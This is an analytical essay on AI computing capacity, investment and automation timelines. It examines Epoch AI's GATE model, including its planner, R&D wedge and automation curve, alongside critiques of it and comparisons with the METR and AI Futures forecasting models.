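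Even without a large premium, buyers may not have been able to get all the capacity they wanted. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. They concluded that a "compute crunch" was near or had already begun. Axios reported that even record capital spending was not buying enough computing capacity to meet demand, and in November Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply.

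Suppliers kept chip prices fairly steady and made customers wait, rather than raising prices until demand matched supply. That looks more like the growth cap or the construction delay described in the previous section than like a rising cost curve. It also means that sale prices understate how much an extra chip was worth to buyers who were still waiting, though not the resources needed to make one, which GATE's planner has to provide.

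Some of the longest waits are for sites and power, after chips leave the factory. Waits for electrical transformers have reportedly reached five years, and one estimate was that 30% to 50% of the US data centres planned for 2026 would open late or never. Epoch AI's capacity figures would not show these delays, because they count all chips sold, including those that don't yet have a building or a grid connection.

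Delays on that scale would matter less for growth than they first appear to. Suppose planned additions grow 2.5-fold a year and 40% of each year's plan always arrives a year late. Actual additions are then 76% of the plan, because last year's late projects partly make up for this year's:

$$0.6+\frac{0.4}{2.5}=0.76$$

With 40% of planned additions delayed, additions still grow 2.5-fold a year, and the whole path is less than four months behind. If builders cancelled that 40% instead, the path would be nearly seven months behind. Growth slows most in the year when delays first become common. If every earlier project had been on time, additions would grow only 1.5-fold that year.

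Epoch AI's site records do not show widespread failure among the largest projects, but these are a selected group that well-funded companies treated as urgent. Epoch AI says the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 2 had no working chips in February 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents in October and 560,000 in April 2026. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reached 510,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, about half its planned size, and in June Epoch AI expected the other half by November. A builder had earlier set a 2026 target for the campus.

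A shortage of money has not stopped the expansion either, but the companies are getting closer to having to borrow for it. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of the five large American companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's build-out and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

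### The lead-time forecast after one year

In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho set OpenAI's starting growth at 2.2-fold a year, based on the rise in its spending on computation from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025.

Their rule, which adds about a year of lead time for each tenfold expansion, can be tested against 2026. Under the rule, OpenAI's first 2.2-fold expansion takes about 16 months instead of 12, which reduces growth over the first year to 1.8-fold. The table applies this growth to the 15 billion dollars of 2025 and compares the result with what OpenAI committed to spend on computation in 2026, as given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

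| Path from 15 billion dollars in 2025 | Growth in a year | Level in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with longer lead times | 1.8× | $27 billion |
| Old trend continued | 2.2× | $33 billion |
| OpenAI's commitment | 3.3× | about $50 billion |

OpenAI's spending has grown faster than the trend that was expected to slow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the company's spending on computation was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

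The starting rate may have been too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* puts OpenAI's expected bill for 2025 at around three times that of 2024. In that case, the bill's growth rate held steady after the forecast.

Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity. A laboratory's spending grows faster than its capacity when a shortage raises chip prices, and more slowly when computation gets cheaper. The average performance per dollar of new chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023, so cheaper computation has probably had the larger effect, although long rental contracts delay the benefit. OpenAI's capacity is unlikely to have grown only 1.8-fold while its spending tripled.

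Edelman and Ho seem to have been wrong that investors would wait for the results of one expansion before beginning the next. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's Abilene site had a quarter of its planned capacity. Epoch AI was already tracking seven other sites for Stargate, the company's data centre programme, and none of the seven had working chips. OpenAI and its partners had started the next round, and parts of the one after it, long before they could see what the first round earned.

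The assumed construction times were also too long for projects of this size. Edelman and Ho allowed two to three years for a project costing 10 to 30 billion dollars. Colossus 2 is probably in that range, since the chips alone for its first 560,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about 8 billion dollars at the average price of Nvidia's GB200. That capacity was running within about 14 months of the first entry in Epoch AI's record.

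Growth has slowed in the world's total computing capacity, but not at the leading laboratories. Growth in quarterly additions fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, and most of that fall came before the forecast appeared in September 2025. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further decline since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Longer lead times could have contributed to the slowdown, though growth also had to slow once the 2023 surge was over.

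AI laboratories' computing capacity can grow faster than the world's for a while if they use a larger share of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If their share was 25%, and their capacity grew 3.5-fold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, their share would grow by a factor of about 1.35 a year and reach 100% in four to five years. Their growth would have to slow before then, because Google, Meta and many other companies also want chips.

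Edelman and Ho's forecast was wrong about its first year, but its most important claim is about expansions that have not happened yet. OpenAI's $50 billion is still well below the $300 billion at which they expected a laboratory to need new chip factories.

Plans for the largest sites give an early hint that growth may slow. In June 2026, the biggest project on Epoch AI's list was Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Edelman and Ho had expected a Hyperion cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts to be completed in late 2029 or 2030, so Meta appears to have brought its schedule forward. Even so, going from the 1.1 million expected at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million 18 months later means doubling every ten months, compared with every seven months up to now. Companies may still announce larger or faster projects for 2027, but a site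 as big as Hyperion would have to be well under way already.

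## Why the models invest more than investors do

GATE's planner would have spent far more on AI than investors did from 2022 to 2026, even though that build-out was fast by ordinary standards. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 alone is 25 trillion dollars, about 24% of world output. The announcement of *GATE* three months earlier had put the figure at 20% of world output and called it unrealistic. The model's starting values for AI spending total 305 billion dollars a year, so the planner immediately raises spending about 80-fold.

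### How the planner decides

Each year the planner divides up the world's output and its computing capacity in whatever way maximises the lifetime welfare of an average household:

$$\max\int_0^\infty e^{-(\beta-g_L)t}\,\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}\,dt$$

Here $c$ is consumption per person, $g_L$ is population growth and $\beta$ is the discount rate, 5% a year. The parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, doubling a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth 63% less to them.

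By default, the planner knows the whole future, including that AI will eventually be able to do every task. The program that solves the model starts with trial choices for every year, calculates the welfare they produce and adjusts them until it finds no further improvement. According to *GATE*, it does this for 160 years at once and reports the first 80. The first year's choices don't have to match actual spending in 2025.

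The welfare formula implies that an investment has to earn at least

$$r=\beta+\eta g$$

where $g$ is growth in consumption per person. With world output growing 3% a year, $r$ is about 9%.

Potlogea and Ho explain the 25 trillion dollars by how much full automation would be worth. The world's workers earn around 50 trillion dollars a year, and full automation would let AI do all of their work. Suppose full automation is ten years away and adds 50 trillion dollars a year to output. Reaching it one year sooner adds another year of that gain, worth about 20 trillion dollars today at a required return of 9%.

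Faster growth weakens this argument less than one might expect. If consumption per person grew 20% a year, the required return would be 34%, and a gain of 50 trillion dollars in ten years would be worth 1.7 trillion today. But the economy would be about seven times larger by then, and if the gain grew in proportion, it would be worth about 12 trillion today.

### Why steep costs do not stop the planner

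Adjustment costs reduce the amount of computing capacity the planner buys more than they reduce its spending. According to Epoch AI's announcement, investment in the supply of computation may exceed 10% of world output, or 11 trillion dollars. If the whole starting stock is $10^{28}$ operations a year, then under the model's cost formula, 11 trillion dollars buys capacity that would cost only 43 billion at the base price. The average unit costs about 250 times the base price, and the last unit about 900 times.

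The 25 trillion dollars is therefore a poor guide to how much the planner builds. Spending 11 trillion dollars on capacity buys only 3.4 times as much as spending 200 billion, or 4.7 times as much with the larger stock that chip sales imply, $1.7\times10^{29}$. Similarly, a thousandfold rise in software research spending speeds up progress only 2.6-fold at first, because the exponent on dollars is 0.14. If construction were cheaper, the planner's total spending could fall or rise, depending on how much more it built.

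Adjustment costs also give the planner a reason to start early. It knows it will want an enormous compute stock later, and every chip installed now makes that expansion cheaper, because the premium depends on how large additions are relative to the existing stock.

The world saves roughly 30 trillion dollars a year, and replacing worn-out ordinary capital takes about 29 trillion at GATE's depreciation rate. To put 25 trillion into AI, people would have to consume much less or let buildings and machines wear out without replacing them. Epoch AI reports that the planner moves substantial resources out of ordinary capital long before AI produces much in return.

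### What companies spent, and what they could afford

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than 210 billion dollars on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend 720 to 740 billion over the whole year, up from about 400 billion in 2025. These totals include some projects unrelated to AI and leave out other companies, but they are a fair guide to the scale of AI investment. They equal about 0.4% of world output in 2025 and less than 0.7% in 2026.

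A lack of cash does not explain the 2025 figure. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that the four companies' businesses generated 402 billion dollars in cash in the first nine months of 2025, while their capital spending was 257 billion. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than 66 billion buying back their own shares, money they could have used to build more data centres.

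By late 2026, cash had become a constraint. The four companies invested almost all the cash they generated in the first nine months, and Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back shares. With Oracle included, capital spending in the latest quarter was 230 billion dollars, 32 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Epoch AI had projected this in June.

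Borrowing can cover a gap of that size. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five companies issued 218 billion dollars of bonds in nine months, and that Bank of America expects large data centre operators to invest up to 1.16 trillion dollars in 2027. Even the upper figure would be less than a twentieth of what GATE's planner spends in 2025.

Shareholders are already uneasy about current spending. After the third-quarter results, the market value of the four companies fell by nearly 900 billion dollars, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In a November survey of fund managers that PYMNTS Intelligence cites, 52% expected at least one of the large operators to announce a spending cut within six months. GATE's planner needs no approval from lenders or shareholders, because it controls the whole world's output.

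### The R&D wedge

Epoch AI added two optional features to GATE that reduce investment. The first is the R&D wedge, $\xi$, which represents benefits of research that the investor cannot capture. If a laboratory pays for a better training method and its rivals copy it, society gains more than the laboratory does. By default, the planner counts the whole gain, including the part a company would ignore because it goes to others.

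The documentation and section 6 of *GATE* print the same formula for the effect of one more dollar of hardware research on the growth rate of hardware efficiency, $g_H$:

$$\frac{\partial g_H}{\partial I}=\theta\lambda H^{-\phi}\left(\frac{I}{\xi}\right)^{\lambda-1}$$

This appears to be a mistake. The paper states that the planner sees only $I/\xi$ of its investment, which means replacing $I^\lambda$ with $(I/\xi)^\lambda$ in the research equation. Differentiating that gives

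$$\frac{\partial g_H}{\partial I}=\frac{1}{\xi}\,\theta\lambda H^{-\phi}\left(\frac{I}{\xi}\right)^{\lambda-1}$$

The missing factor of $1/\xi$ reverses the effect. Since $\lambda-1$ is negative, dividing $I$ by the wedge inside the brackets makes the printed expression larger, so research looks more rewarding.

An appendix to the paper describes a third version, in which the planner underestimates the return to research by a factor of $\xi$. The table compares all three for a wedge of 10 and a $\lambda$ of 0.14, assuming the value of a given efficiency gain stays the same.

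| Version of the wedge | Expected return on one more research dollar | Research spending the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed | 7.2 times as high | 10 times as much |
| Formula with $1/\xi$ restored | 28% lower | 31% less |
| Return divided by the wedge | 90% lower | 93% less |

The corrected formula does little to restrain investment. Dividing investment by 10 before raising it to the power of 0.14 lowers the expected return by only 28%, whereas someone who sets the wedge to 10 probably means that investors capture a tenth of the benefits, as in the last row.

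The sources also disagree about how the wedge affects progress. The documentation says that it lowers the return to society as well as the investor's return, which makes it a conservative assumption. In the paper's solution method, the wedge lowers only the returns the planner uses to make its plan, and the simulation then applies the true returns. With the corrected formula and a wedge of 10, the paper's method cuts spending by 31% but slows efficiency growth by only about 5% at first, because spending has little effect on growth when $\lambda$ is 0.14. If the wedge also makes each research dollar less productive, growth slows by 31%.

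In Epoch AI's own runs, a wedge of 10 barely changed AI investment in 2025. Potlogea and Ho infer that uncaptured benefits can't fully explain why companies invest so little. The result is weak evidence for that, since the wedge may have lowered the expected return by much less than a factor of 10. The wedge also applies only to research. Leaving out chips is reasonable because they are ordinary private property, but the wedge also leaves out what rivals can learn from an expensive training run.

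### Doubt about how much AI can automate

The second brake is investor uncertainty. The planner doesn't know what share of tasks AI will ever be able to do, so it considers several possible limits. Automation follows the same path under each one until it reaches that limit and levels off. The planner maximises expected welfare across these possibilities and rules out a limit once automation passes it.

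In the documentation's example, investors start with a 50% chance that AI can do at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it can do at most 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do everything. When automation passes half, the first possibility is gone. Epoch AI then splits its 50% evenly between the other two:

$$30\%+25\%=55\%,\qquad 20\%+25\%=45\%$$

When automation passes 80%, investors become certain that AI can do everything.

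The even split contradicts the paper's rule, which is the standard one from probability theory. The rule divides each remaining probability by their total, so the probability of the 80% limit becomes $30/50=60\%$ and that of full automation becomes $20/50=40\%$. Full automation should still be two thirds as likely as the 80% limit after the news, because automation would pass half in either case.

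The difference is small here but can be large when one possibility is very unlikely. If the last two chances had been 49% and 1%, the even split would raise the chance of full automation to 26%, and the paper's rule would raise it only to 2%.

The discrepancy can't have affected the run that Potlogea and Ho report, because that run gave automation a 50% chance of stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance of reaching all of them. Once automation passes 30%, both rules make the planner certain that it will reach all tasks. Adding this uncertainty to a wedge of 10 cut AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%. That still leaves 16 or 17 trillion dollars, around 40 times what the four companies spent.

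Stronger doubt about the payoff could explain much more of the gap. In GATE's cost formula, the last unit of capacity costs about 20 times as much when the planner spends 11 trillion dollars as when it spends 200 billion. Investors who gave the planner's payoff a 5% chance, and expected nothing otherwise, would therefore spend roughly 200 billion. The calculation is rough because it holds the value of capacity fixed while the amount built changes, but it suggests that a 20-fold difference in expected value could produce a 55-fold difference in spending.

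The add-on also leaves out some of the doubts that matter most to real investors. Every path is the same until it reaches its limit, so the planner always knows how much computation the next task requires and has little doubt about timing. The true limit is also always the highest one that investors consider, so they are never disappointed.

Neither diminishing returns to AI research nor the costs of rapid computing expansion prevent very fast growth in Epoch AI's simulations. By default, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with both constraints and a third, which stops workers from moving out of automated tasks. In that run, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks and exceeded 30% around full automation.

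### Competing companies instead of a planner

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub calls the planner a reasonable place to start. If markets were complete enough, competing companies would make the same choices as the planner, apart from the effects of research spillovers. But he thinks Epoch AI should have studied how taxes, subsidies and other distortions change the results, since these distortions can greatly affect timelines.

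Distortions can also cause too much investment. Golub gives the example of a market in which the winner takes nearly everything, so companies overspend early to secure a future monopoly. Suppose five laboratories compete with equal chances for a prize worth 5 trillion dollars. Each can justify spending up to 1 trillion, so together they might spend 5 trillion, even if a single project costing 1 trillion would have produced the same AI system.

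The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin make a similar point in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of the podcast Empiricrafting. GATE puts all training computation into one run, whereas Benzell would divide it among five leading laboratories. He adds that this might delay progress by only about a year, because computation grows so quickly. His estimate is about right if the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year. Such duplication wastes a lot of money but doesn't change the path of AI very much.

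Fradkin guesses that the benefits companies don't capture outweigh the effect of racing, so they invest too little overall. Both effects can occur at once, with laboratories spending too much on rival training runs and too little on research that anyone could use. GATE can't represent this because it applies a single wedge to hardware and software research and none to training.

Golub also questions whether faster AI research is good for society on balance. Companies ignore the harms they cause others as well as the benefits, and he mentions political instability and loss of control over weapons and biological hazards. The planner's objective includes only consumption, so it leaves out these harms. Potlogea and Ho agree that the harms are a reason not to invest more, but still think the simulations are some evidence that the world invests too little.

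Benzell's main objection is to how the model determines saving. Full automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. The model leaves out both effects because it assumes a single household that plans for the whole world. Benzell would let users set the saving rate themselves, and says he suggested this to Epoch AI a year before the episode.

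Golub criticises the fixed value of $\rho$, which determines how much unautomated tasks hold back the rest. He expects the relationship between people and AI to change, for example if AI systems that once assisted experienced workers begin to supervise them. Potlogea and Ho report that growth still accelerated in most runs with much stronger bottlenecks. This is a good response to the objection that Epoch AI chose the wrong value, but it doesn't address Golub's doubt that any fixed value is adequate.

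Epoch AI also replies that critics fault GATE for opposite reasons. In a second published review, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the model effectively ignores AI systems that accelerate research by working faster or better than people. Correcting this would probably lead the planner to invest even more in AI, widening the gap with actual spending.

*GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out market power, competition between laboratories and strategic decisions about when to release a system. It also has no interest rates, so a sudden demand for 25 trillion dollars can't make borrowing more expensive. Potlogea and Ho suggest further reasons for low investment, including fear of future taxes and regulation, the unknown cost of robots, and flaws in GATE that investors can see. They can't identify the main reason.

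The possibility that the model is flawed deserves the most weight. With its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The $25 trillion investment figure depends on the same optimistic assumptions about automation, so the gap between it and actual spending is weak evidence that investors are making a mistake.

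### A planner with a smaller prize

DICE-AI, a model from August 2026, also has a planner with perfect foresight but assumes much slower growth. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add an AI sector to DICE, a long-established model of the economy and the climate. They consider two cases, one in which AI resembles earlier information technology and one in which it resembles a new industrial revolution. By 2100, output per person grows 2.1% a year in the first case and 4.1% in the second, compared with 1.8% in DICE without AI.

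The optimal share of output invested in AI first falls and then rises, because AI raises output in two ways. One is faster growth in general productivity, $A$, which GATE holds constant:

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A}=g_0+\theta\,(y-y_0)\,A^{-b}$$

Here $g_0$ is the growth DICE already assumes, $y$ is the output of the AI sector, and $y_0$ is the AI output already implicit in DICE. Because $b$ is positive, the same amount of AI output adds less growth as productivity rises. If this were AI's only effect, the best time to invest would be early, and the share would decline.

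The other effect is automation, which raises capital's share of income. Its benefits grow slowly because a larger role for capital is worth more once each worker has more capital. Automation alone would therefore make the investment share rise over time. When both effects are included, diminishing returns to research dominate at first and automation later. In the information-technology case without climate damage, the investment share is about 2.1% in 2050 and 3.7% in 2100.

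Climate damage makes AI investment less profitable, and policies that limit warming recover most of the loss. In the industrial-revolution case, the planner invests 5.1% of output in AI in 2100 if governments do little about emissions and 12.7% if they keep warming below 2°C.

GATE's planner instead invests to reach full automation sooner. Once AI can do every task, more training has no value in the model, and the computation devoted to it falls to zero. DICE-AI has no such endpoint. It also has no adjustment costs, so its planner can build up a small initial stock of AI capital very quickly, which probably adds to the high early spending.

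That early spending is surprisingly close to GATE's. Ye and colleagues report the planner's 2025 spending on cutting emissions, both in total and per dollar of AI investment. Dividing the total by the per-dollar figure implies AI investment of about 4 trillion dollars in the information-technology case and 20 trillion in the industrial-revolution case. Because the reported figures are rounded, the actual amounts could be roughly 2 to 9 trillion and 14 to 30 trillion. Even at the low end of these ranges, a planner can want to spend trillions of dollars on AI immediately without expecting growth anywhere near 20% a year.

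## Effects on projected automation dates

The projected date of full automation depends on how fast effective compute grows and how much of it full automation requires. In GATE, a fixed curve links the size of the largest training run to the share of tasks AI can do. Epoch AI lists the curve's two parameters, along with the returns to hardware and software research, among those that most affect the model's results.

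### From effective compute to automated tasks

Between a lower threshold $C_{\min}$ and a requirement for full automation $T$, the share of tasks that AI can do is

$$f=f_0+(1-f_0)\,\frac{\log C-\log C_{\min}}{\log T-\log C_{\min}}$$

$C$ is the effective compute of the largest training run, including an allowance for inference. The share stays at $f_0$ when $C$ is below $C_{\min}$ and is 100% when $C$ is above $T$. Epoch AI calculated $f_0$, about 10%, from current spending on running AI.

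The default value of $T$ is $10^{36.5}$ operations. It comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI system by analogy with the human brain and evolution. Epoch AI considers values from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ plausible.

The threshold depends on a setting called the FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The largest training run at the start of 2025 took about $5\times10^{25}$ operations, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps, below $T$. Epoch AI assumes that automation rises over the last 55% of that distance, so the rise starts at about $10^{30.6}$ operations, and each tenfold increase after that adds 15% of all tasks. The 55% is a rough guess based on projections from studies of substantial automation within a decade and a growth trend that adds five orders of magnitude in that time. Epoch AI's range is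 40% to 80%.

More computation at inference can make up for part of a shortfall in training. In GATE, running a system with 100 times more computation has the same effect as making the training run 10 times larger. The model allows up to 100,000 times more inference computation, which is equivalent to increasing training by 2.5 orders of magnitude.

### The default after 2025 and 2026

The $10^{36.5}$ requirement looks too high, partly because of its units. Cotra's estimate was for 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE measures effective compute with 2025 algorithms, and Epoch AI's documentation describes no conversion between the two. Five years of software progress would lower the requirement 14-fold at 70% a year, or 243-fold at threefold a year.

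Recent progress also fits the curve badly. Suppose the largest training runs doubled to $10^{26}$ operations by the end of 2026, which is generous for most of that year's Claude models, and software efficiency tripled each year. With the full allowance for inference, effective compute would be about $3\times10^{29}$, still only one-thirteenth of the threshold. The curve implies that AI could then do no more of the world's work than at the start of 2025. Only software progress of about tenfold a year would have brought effective compute close to the threshold.

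According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. Software is a small part of the economy, and $f$ also covers physical work, so these gains may amount to only a few per cent of all tasks. Even an increase that small would make it wrong to draw $f$ as a flat line.

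For the curve to start rising by the end of 2026, either $T$ has to fall to about $10^{34}$ with the FLOP gap still at 55%, or the gap has to widen to about 65% with $T$ still at $10^{36.5}$. A 65% gap is well within Epoch AI's range. Early automation might therefore mean that full automation is closer, or only that the path to it is longer and more gradual. Progress in 2025 and 2026 is much better evidence about where the curve starts than about where it ends.

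### A worked timeline

The following calculation is an illustration of how the assumptions interact, not a forecast. It uses GATE's default $T$ and starts from $5\times10^{25}$ operations at the beginning of 2025. Inference supplies 2.5 of the 10.8 orders of magnitude, so growth in effective compute has to supply the other 8.3. If capacity grows $q$-fold a year, software efficiency grows $s$-fold, and the largest training run keeps a constant share of capacity, the wait in years is

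$$t=\frac{8.3}{\log_{10}q+\log_{10}s}$$

If software improves 70% a year and capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, together they add 0.75 orders of magnitude annually, and full automation takes about 11 years. It takes 13 years if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and 16 if capacity only doubles each year.

The table also varies software progress. The rows with a ceiling use GATE's default of 10,000 times the 2025 level and its formula for how progress slows on the way to that ceiling. They assume that research budgets grow just enough to offset the rising difficulty of new ideas.

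| Software progress per year | Software ceiling | Years if capacity grows 3.3× | Years if capacity grows 2.5× | Years if capacity grows 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not relevant | 16.0 | 20.9 | 27.6 |
| 1.7× | None | 11.1 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| 1.7× | 10,000 | 12.1 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| 3× | None | 8.3 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| 3× | 10,000 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| 10× | None | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 10× | 10,000 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 14.6 |

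If software gains have no ceiling and software improves tenfold a year, cutting the annual growth of computing capacity from 3.3-fold to twofold delays automation by only a little less than a year. With the ceiling, software can supply at most four of the 8.3 orders of magnitude required and chips have to supply the rest, so the same cut delays automation by five and a half years. However quickly researchers reach the ceiling, automation takes at least 8.3 years if capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, or 14.3 years if it doubles annually.

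The ceiling therefore affects the date more than it first appears to. At 70% a year, it delays full automation by only one year when capacity grows 3.3-fold, because software is still far from its limit when full automation arrives. The delay is three years when capacity doubles, because software has more time to approach its limit.

Rising difficulty has a smaller effect. If the software research budget never grows, nothing offsets the difficulty exponent $\phi$. In the case with a ceiling, 70% initial progress and 3.3-fold capacity growth, the wait for automation then rises from 12.1 years to 12.7 with the $\phi$ in Epoch AI's documentation, and to 13.3 with the larger $\phi$ in *GATE*. The increase is small because capacity supplies most of the growth in this case.

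The requirement, $T$, affects the projected date more than either factor. With the fastest capacity growth and no ceiling, raising $T$ from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$, the range given by Epoch AI, lengthens the wait for automation from about 6 years to about 17. Each tenfold increase in $T$ adds 16 months.

These dates mark when AI becomes able to do every task, using as much extra inference computation as GATE allows. The hardest tasks would still need the full 100,000-fold increase in inference at that point, so one digital worker would need $10^{29}$ effective operations a year instead of $10^{24}$. If the computation available for running AI had grown as fast as the training runs, it would supply about 20 million digital workers on the hardest task, compared with a human labour force of 3.6 billion in the model. Eliminating the need for extra inference takes another 2.5 orders of magnitude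 of training, or more than three further years.

### Late chips and slow chips

A fixed construction delay does not change the growth rate of capacity, so its effect on the date is limited.

With computing capacity growing 3.3-fold a year and software 1.7-fold, capacity accounts for 69% of the growth in effective compute. If every chip arrives two years late, full automation comes about 1.4 years late, because software keeps improving in the meantime. If software grows tenfold a year, the same two-year chip delay sets automation back by only about eight months. With software growing 1.7-fold a year, a one-time loss of half the world's capacity would delay automation by less than five months, if capacity then kept growing at its old rate.

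These results assume that researchers can keep improving software without new chips. If the computing available for experiments limits research instead, software progress might be proportional to capacity growth, equaling 70% a year when capacity grows 3.3-fold. Without a ceiling, halving the growth rate of computation would then exactly double the wait, which is still 11 years at 3.3-fold growth but rises to 14 years at 2.5-fold growth and 19 at twofold growth.

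Adjustment costs delay the projected automation date by slowing the growth of computing capacity. The delay is small if laboratories can move money into software that still has plenty of room to improve, but large if software has little room left to improve or if experiments need the chips that laboratories could not add.

### When task length depends on computation

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on the assumption that experiments are the only input to algorithmic research. They predict an AI system's time horizon, as METR measures it, from the effective compute used to train the system. Writing $Y$ for the time horizon, their result is

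$$g_Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\right)g_C$$

where $g_C$ is the growth rate of computation for training and experiments together, and $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in task length from 1% more training compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs. The return to research, $\lambda/\phi$, adds the effect of better algorithms. If $\gamma$ and the return are constant, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the time horizon.

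The main evidence that $\gamma$ is constant is that computation and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, task length rose roughly linearly with training compute over four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for models trained on an inefficient balance of data and size. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

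They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which computation grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that projection, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because more of the progress towards 80% reliability falls in the slow period.

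The exact dates already look too late. OpenAI's spending on computation has grown faster than expected, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. The proportional relationship could still hold after a slowdown, but it has a weakness that affects the first few years. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress adjusts to a new rate of compute growth with a half-life of months. In their research equation, the half-life is about

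$$\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda\,g_C}$$

This is seven months if computation grows 3.3-fold a year and $\lambda$ is 1, and two and a half years if growth drops to twofold and $\lambda$ is 0.4. Algorithms would then keep improving quickly for some time after construction slowed, and milestones close to the slowdown would arrive earlier than the formula implies.

The larger problem is how Whitfill and colleagues treat research labour. In their model, no amount of AI labour speeds up research, which rules out acceleration through software alone. In an appendix, they add human researchers and find that the result still holds if growth in labour slows along with growth in computation. That assumption is reasonable for staff hired from the same budget, but much less so for AI systems, whose research labour can grow through better algorithms even if the numbers of staff and chips do not.

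### What other models find most sensitive

GATE's published results are more about growth than automation dates. Epoch AI promises a sensitivity analysis in the model's documentation but doesn't include one, so its list of influential parameters is based on experience with the model. Potlogea and Ho report that growth above 30% a year generally requires AI to be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks. On the default curve, with capacity growing 3.3-fold and software 1.7-fold, AI reaches that range after about seven to eight and a half years, compared with 11 for full automation. A slowdown late in the process could therefore delay full automation without delaying most of the economic change that precedes it.

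Tom Davidson's 2023 report focused on how long the transition would last. His median was about three years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, with roughly a one-in-four chance of less than a year and a one-in-five chance of more than ten. He based this duration on how much effective compute would have to increase and how fast it would grow. His best guess for the required increase was about four orders of magnitude, compared with a little over five on GATE's default curve. If effective compute grew by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, an increase of four orders of magnitude would take more than five years. The transition is faster in Davidson's model because spending rises once AI's potential is widely recognized, and because AI increasingly helps with the research.

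METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters to predict when AI could do more than 99% of AI research and development. Its median prediction is late 2032 if compute keeps growing at current rates. To see how each parameter affected the date, METR varied one at a time and drew the others from their plausible ranges. The date moved back most when the difficulty exponent was higher or when automation rose more slowly with effective compute. The other parameters had modest effects.

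In METR's model, AI systems do a growing share of the research, so diminishing returns matter more than in the worked timeline. AI efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold by 2035 in most of METR's simulations. Much of that range lies above GATE's default ceiling of 10,000, so adding the ceiling would change many simulations considerably.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains a more detailed model with 33 parameters. It predicts when AI will fully automate coding, then when it will outperform the best human researchers, and how fast progress will be in between. Its research equation is close to GATE's without the ceiling, with $\beta$ as the difficulty exponent. The input, research effort, is the number of experiments that people and AI systems can run multiplied by their research taste. More computation allows more experiments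 and larger training runs. More effective compute also improves the AI systems' taste. If each doubling of effective compute adds more than $\beta$ doublings of taste, progress can keep accelerating through taste alone.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) projected full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because it modeled a smaller AI speedup to research before coding was fully automated.

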